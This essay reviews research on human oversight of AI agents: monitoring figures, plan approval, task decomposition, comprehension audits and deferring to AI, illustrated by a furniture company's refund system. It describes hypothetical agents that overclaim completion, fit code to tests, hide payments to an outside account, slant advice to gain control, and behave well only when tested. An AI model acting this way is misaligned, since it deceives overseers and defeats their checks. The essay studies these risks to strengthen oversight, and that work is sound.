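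OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, made up a minimal share. This fits the company's statement that people set the research priorities, but is weak evidence because planning takes few words. If an agent wrote both the furniture company's two-page strategy memo and 40,000 lines of code, the memo would be a tiny share of the total.

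Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

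"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and thinks human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of models' work. That is one person's impression, but the amount of code to read has grown. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

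Software does most of the checking of single actions at Anthropic. In August, its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. Another system reviews agents' finished work. IT之家 reports that this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people receive the 50 or so with the highest priority. A person therefore sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be enough if the software ranks them well, but the published figures don't include how many of the other 99,950 a person would have found alarming.

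In a 2026 keynote cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. A closer match at Anthropic is the 80% of merged code that Claude writes. Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable because it counts work in which AI took the lead, while Google's figure counts code that AI wrote. Google's figure doesn't show how closely the engineers read the code before they approved it.

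The records suggest that people now give most of their attention to goals, plans and moments when something seems to be going wrong. They increasingly leave individual commands to software, and they read finished code less closely as the amount of it grows. But the records cover what supervisors did, such as rejecting a plan or writing a comment, and not the serious faults they missed. A manager at the furniture company could reject two plans in five and interrupt every third session, and look very attentive by these measures, without noticing that none of the approved plans mentioned gift cards.

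## At which level could people oversee more capable AI?

Supervisors won't have more time as agents work faster and take on larger jobs, so they will have to choose which judgements to keep for themselves. They could approve goals and plans while software checks everything below that level. They could divide work until each piece is easy to verify, or examine a few pieces in depth. Or they could collect evidence that an AI system deserves trust, then accept its judgement on work they can't check.

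### Approving goals and plans

Suppose the furniture company's manager approves the plan for the payments system, and automated tests, AI reviewers and monitors check the rest. This makes good use of the manager's knowledge, which is mostly about what the company wants. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people see different information at each point of oversight, so someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a low-level command. For example, a manager who approves "Refund customers within two days" can't tell from the plan whether the code will send pounds or pence.

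An agent also makes later decisions that change what the plan meant. The plan might count the 30-day refund window from delivery, while the agent counts it from the order date and doesn't mention the change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for systems that pick out the few decisions in a long job that a person should verify. Its cases include requirements the agent left out and substitutions that quietly change what a program does.

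Without such a filter, the manager would have to read the agent's own account of its steps. In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026), people who did this missed small errors with large effects. Redesigned displays gave them useful context but could also encourage them to rely too much on the agent.

Timing also matters, because a manager who sees a decision after the payment has gone out can't stop the payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Forty made the agent's access to tools clear, but only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent. Companies may have better controls that they haven't described in public.

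### Why a supervisor might stop checking

Approving plans works only if the person can still judge them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, its supervisor gets less practice and loses track of the details, and so is least prepared for the rare cases that most need a person. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

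The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models will learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is mixed. Some of it is personal accounts and early brain recordings of people writing essays. Bodkin and colleagues cite stronger evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. People might adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while keeping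 track of a many-step plan.

Their remedies include having supervisors write down their own view before seeing the agent's and regularly do the work without AI. Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to game the measures.

Even an alert and skilled person may have good reasons not to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a rational worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend on checking the result. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the worker is right with probability *w*, and checking catches a share φ of the AI's errors, which the worker then redoes, a delegated task succeeds with probability

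*a* + (1 − *a*) · φ · *w*

More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

We can apply the paper's illustrative numbers to an employee who settles refund disputes. The AI is right 65% of the time and the employee 75%. A right decision is worth 8 points to the employee and 14 to the company, while a wrong one loses the employee 6 points and the company 12. Suppose settling a dispute by hand takes 2.5 points of effort. The company counts 30% of the employee's effort as its own loss.

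| What the employee does | Right decisions | Value to employee | Value to company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the dispute by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks well | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The employee in the last row catches about 58% of the AI's errors, so both the employee and the company gain from the AI. An employee who is worse at checking might catch only 17% with full effort. That employee would lose 1 point from the effort and gain less than half a point from the checking, so the rational choice is to delegate without checking. The employee then gains 1.1 points compared with working by hand, and the company loses nearly 2.

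A small improvement in the AI can trigger this switch. Suppose the poor checker loses only 1.3 points by settling a dispute by hand. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the poor checker does everything by hand. At 66%, delegating becomes slightly more attractive and the poor checker delegates everything, so the improvement lowers the value to the company from 7.1 to 5.2.

Better tools for checking would help with this problem, but rest breaks wouldn't, because nobody in the model is tired or biased. The company could also make the employee bear more of the loss from mistakes, although Huang and colleagues find that changing incentives doesn't always benefit the company. Their model assumes that the company judges only results, but a company that keeps complete records could at least see whether the employee opened the AI's work before approving it.

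### Dividing work until each part is checkable

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal delegates a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal keeps dividing the task until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

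"Build a good payments system" would fail this condition. The company could divide it into charging cards, making refunds and matching the bank's records, then divide refunds into rules such as "never return more than the customer paid". The contract for each piece would specify how to check the work, what the agent may do and how often the agent must report. Irreversible actions would need stricter limits than drafts. Very small, routine tasks could skip the procedure, because arranging the contract would take more effort than the task is worth.

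The agent shouldn't decide whether it has met the contract. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) reports that across seven language models, agents claimed to have finished more often than they passed the official checks, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. It proposes that the agent only suggest that a task is complete and that a separate program decide whether to accept the work, based on evidence the specification allows.

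AI can also help write the checks. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model breaks a person's intention into small constraints, and a program then proves whether the agent's behaviour satisfies them. The last stage therefore doesn't depend on opinion, but the language model can still leave out a constraint, such as one about gift cards.

Some judgements, such as how much independence from the payments provider is worth, can't be divided this way. A strict version of the rule would forbid delegating them, and under it Ouchi's research laboratory could have delegated almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by reserving some parts for people and asking for repeated human feedback on matters of taste. They also accept that tasks that are hard to verify need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

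### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose random checks of whether people still understand what their AI agents produce, which would leave most work unexamined. In a "comprehension audit", independent experts choose one contribution to an AI company's research and question the people responsible for it. A contribution is a unit of work with its own purpose, such as a feature or a project, and may contain hundreds of code changes.

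The auditors first study the code and records, then call a meeting at short notice that lasts perhaps 90 minutes at most. The contributors have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to produce answers. They must deeply understand the design, the code's behaviour and the development process, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody may know.

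Somebody has to know each important aspect, but no one person needs to know them all. A single critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers about an important part, is enough to fail. The company must then pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its right to release work, and the company can be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Smaller gaps lead to a conditional pass with a deadline.

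If a share *r* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* at 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. At a failure rate of 25%, nine audits are enough, but a rate of 5% requires 45 and a rate of 1% requires 230. These numbers assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, the company would need 45 audits for the same chance at a failure rate of 10%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding one dangerous contribution.

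Short notice of the meeting makes it harder for contributors to cram, and the auditors ask what people understood when they accepted the work, not what they have learned since. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside supervision and rules that stop companies from choosing their own auditors. To avoid scapegoating, they would keep a failure from affecting anyone's performance review. They answer the possible objection that AI reviewers make human understanding unnecessary by saying that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself.

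No company has tried the full process, and the grading rules are immature. Engineers could also understand the work and still be wrong. They could explain every line of the refund button's code without ever having thought about gift cards, although a good auditor might ask about them. Still, audits could improve even the work that nobody samples. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

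### Work that nobody can test

AI companies want to automate alignment research, which includes some questions that experiments can't settle. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) asks how people could judge the results. They can check the outcome or the process that produced it. For an AI, that process includes the steps of a single job, how developers trained the system, and how it behaves elsewhere.

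How strongly an output counts as evidence often depends on what the judge knows about its source. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A well-argued strategy memo is likewise weaker evidence if the agent that wrote it could have argued equally well for the opposite plan.

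Carlsmith separates research into three kinds. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. In "normal science", they ask less precise questions, such as what an experiment shows, but new data or mathematics can correct a bad answer. In "conceptual" research, which includes philosophy, long-range forecasting and some work on overall safety plans, they mostly have to think and argue. People have a fairly good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last for generations.

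Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, and proposes using that research to improve how conceptual work is evaluated. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to predict how it will behave on even harder ones.

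The last prediction can't be tested directly, and a deceptive AI system could behave well on every problem people can check. Carlsmith recognises this weakness and treats detecting such systems as a separate and especially important task.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

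The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose a company thinks a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 5%, fifty times as high, even though a reviewer might find no fault in any of the papers. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a serious problem for methods such as debate and amplification, which have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors may be correlated.

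### When to defer to the AI

If people can't check some work by any of these methods, they have to leave it undone, do it themselves or trust an AI system with it. Ryan Greenblatt discusses the last option in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Full deference would mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt considers this very risky and would prefer to buy more time, but thinks it may be the best available choice in a rush. The main conditions are:

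1. The AI isn't scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own ends. Nothing else may make the tests misleading either, such as tampered training data or an AI that acts differently because it recognises a test.
2. It roughly matches top human experts at safety research and strategic decisions, and at forming accurate beliefs when feedback is poor.
3. It applies those abilities faithfully to tasks that nobody can check, and continues to do so through the equivalent of years of work.
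4. It accepts correction and shutdown through the official channels, and doesn't try to seize power.

Much of the evidence would come from testing how the AI behaves. Developers would improve the AI until it did well, while trying not to fit it to the particular tests. But the tests have to show how it will behave on work that people couldn't check. Greenblatt expects this to be tricky even with years to prepare, and a mess with only a few months.

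Greenblatt also recommends deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than they need to be. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and they would already work much faster than people. They needn't be perfect if they can make each new generation more trustworthy than the last. Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the first systems are good enough and have a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. But it is unclear how good they have to be, and a small flaw could grow from one generation to the next.

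One objection is that safety experts disagree so much that nobody knows what good judgement would look like. Greenblatt replies that human researchers doing this work would have the same problem, and that AI systems could try several approaches in parallel. That is a fair answer to anyone who would leave the work to people, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is small.

People can also start by deferring to an AI on single tasks. The furniture company could defer to its AI on refund commands, for which the company has thousands of past results, while the owners still make every strategic decision. A good record on commands would give them little reason to trust the same AI with strategy.

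### Three kinds of fault

Carlsmith notes that an employer needs different standards for an employee who makes mistakes, one who wants a good performance review and one who is trying to sabotage the company. The refund button could contain a fault of each kind. The agent might forget that customers can pay with gift cards. It might write code that works only for the fifty test orders. Or it might add code that sends one refund in 5,000 to an outside account and not mention it in its summary.

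| Proposal | Gift cards forgotten | Code fitted to the tests | Hidden payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve plans, AI checks the rest | Found if someone asks how customers pay | Left to the AI checkers | Left to the AI checkers |
| Divide work until it is checkable | Found if one of the rules covers gift cards | Found if the checks use new orders | Found if a separate program checks every payment |
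| Audit a sample in depth | Found if auditors choose the button and ask | Probably found if auditors choose the button | Unlikely to be in the sample |
| Defer to a trusted AI | Found if that AI thinks of it | Tests of the AI may reveal the habit | The AI may behave well whenever it is tested |

The honest mistake meets the specification, so the most useful evidence comes from the levels above, where people know what refunds are for. People may also discover the mistake later from complaints and the accounts, because the agent has no reason to hide it.

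Reading the feature's code or trying a single new order would probably reveal that the code was fitted to the tests, but the plans and goals contain no sign of it. The company should therefore hide some test orders from the agent, and replace them once it has used them to reward or correct the agent.

Finding the hidden payments requires records that the agent can't edit. A reviewer who samples 300 refunds has about a 6% chance of including a diverted one. Similarly, if one contribution out of 500 is faulty, 22 random audits have a 4.4% chance of including it. But a program that uses the bank's records to compare the destination of every refund with the original payment would catch the first diversion. In this case, the best evidence is at the level of individual steps, where people are least reliable but software can check everything.

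That program works because the company knows where each refund should go. Suppose the agent instead slants the strategy memo towards building payments in-house, because it would then control more of the company's systems. Every figure in the memo could be accurate, and the bank's records would show nothing unusual. The company could test the agent on past decisions whose results the agent hasn't seen, and check whether its advice leans towards options that give it more control. But an agent that recognised the test could give honest advice during it and still slant the real memo.
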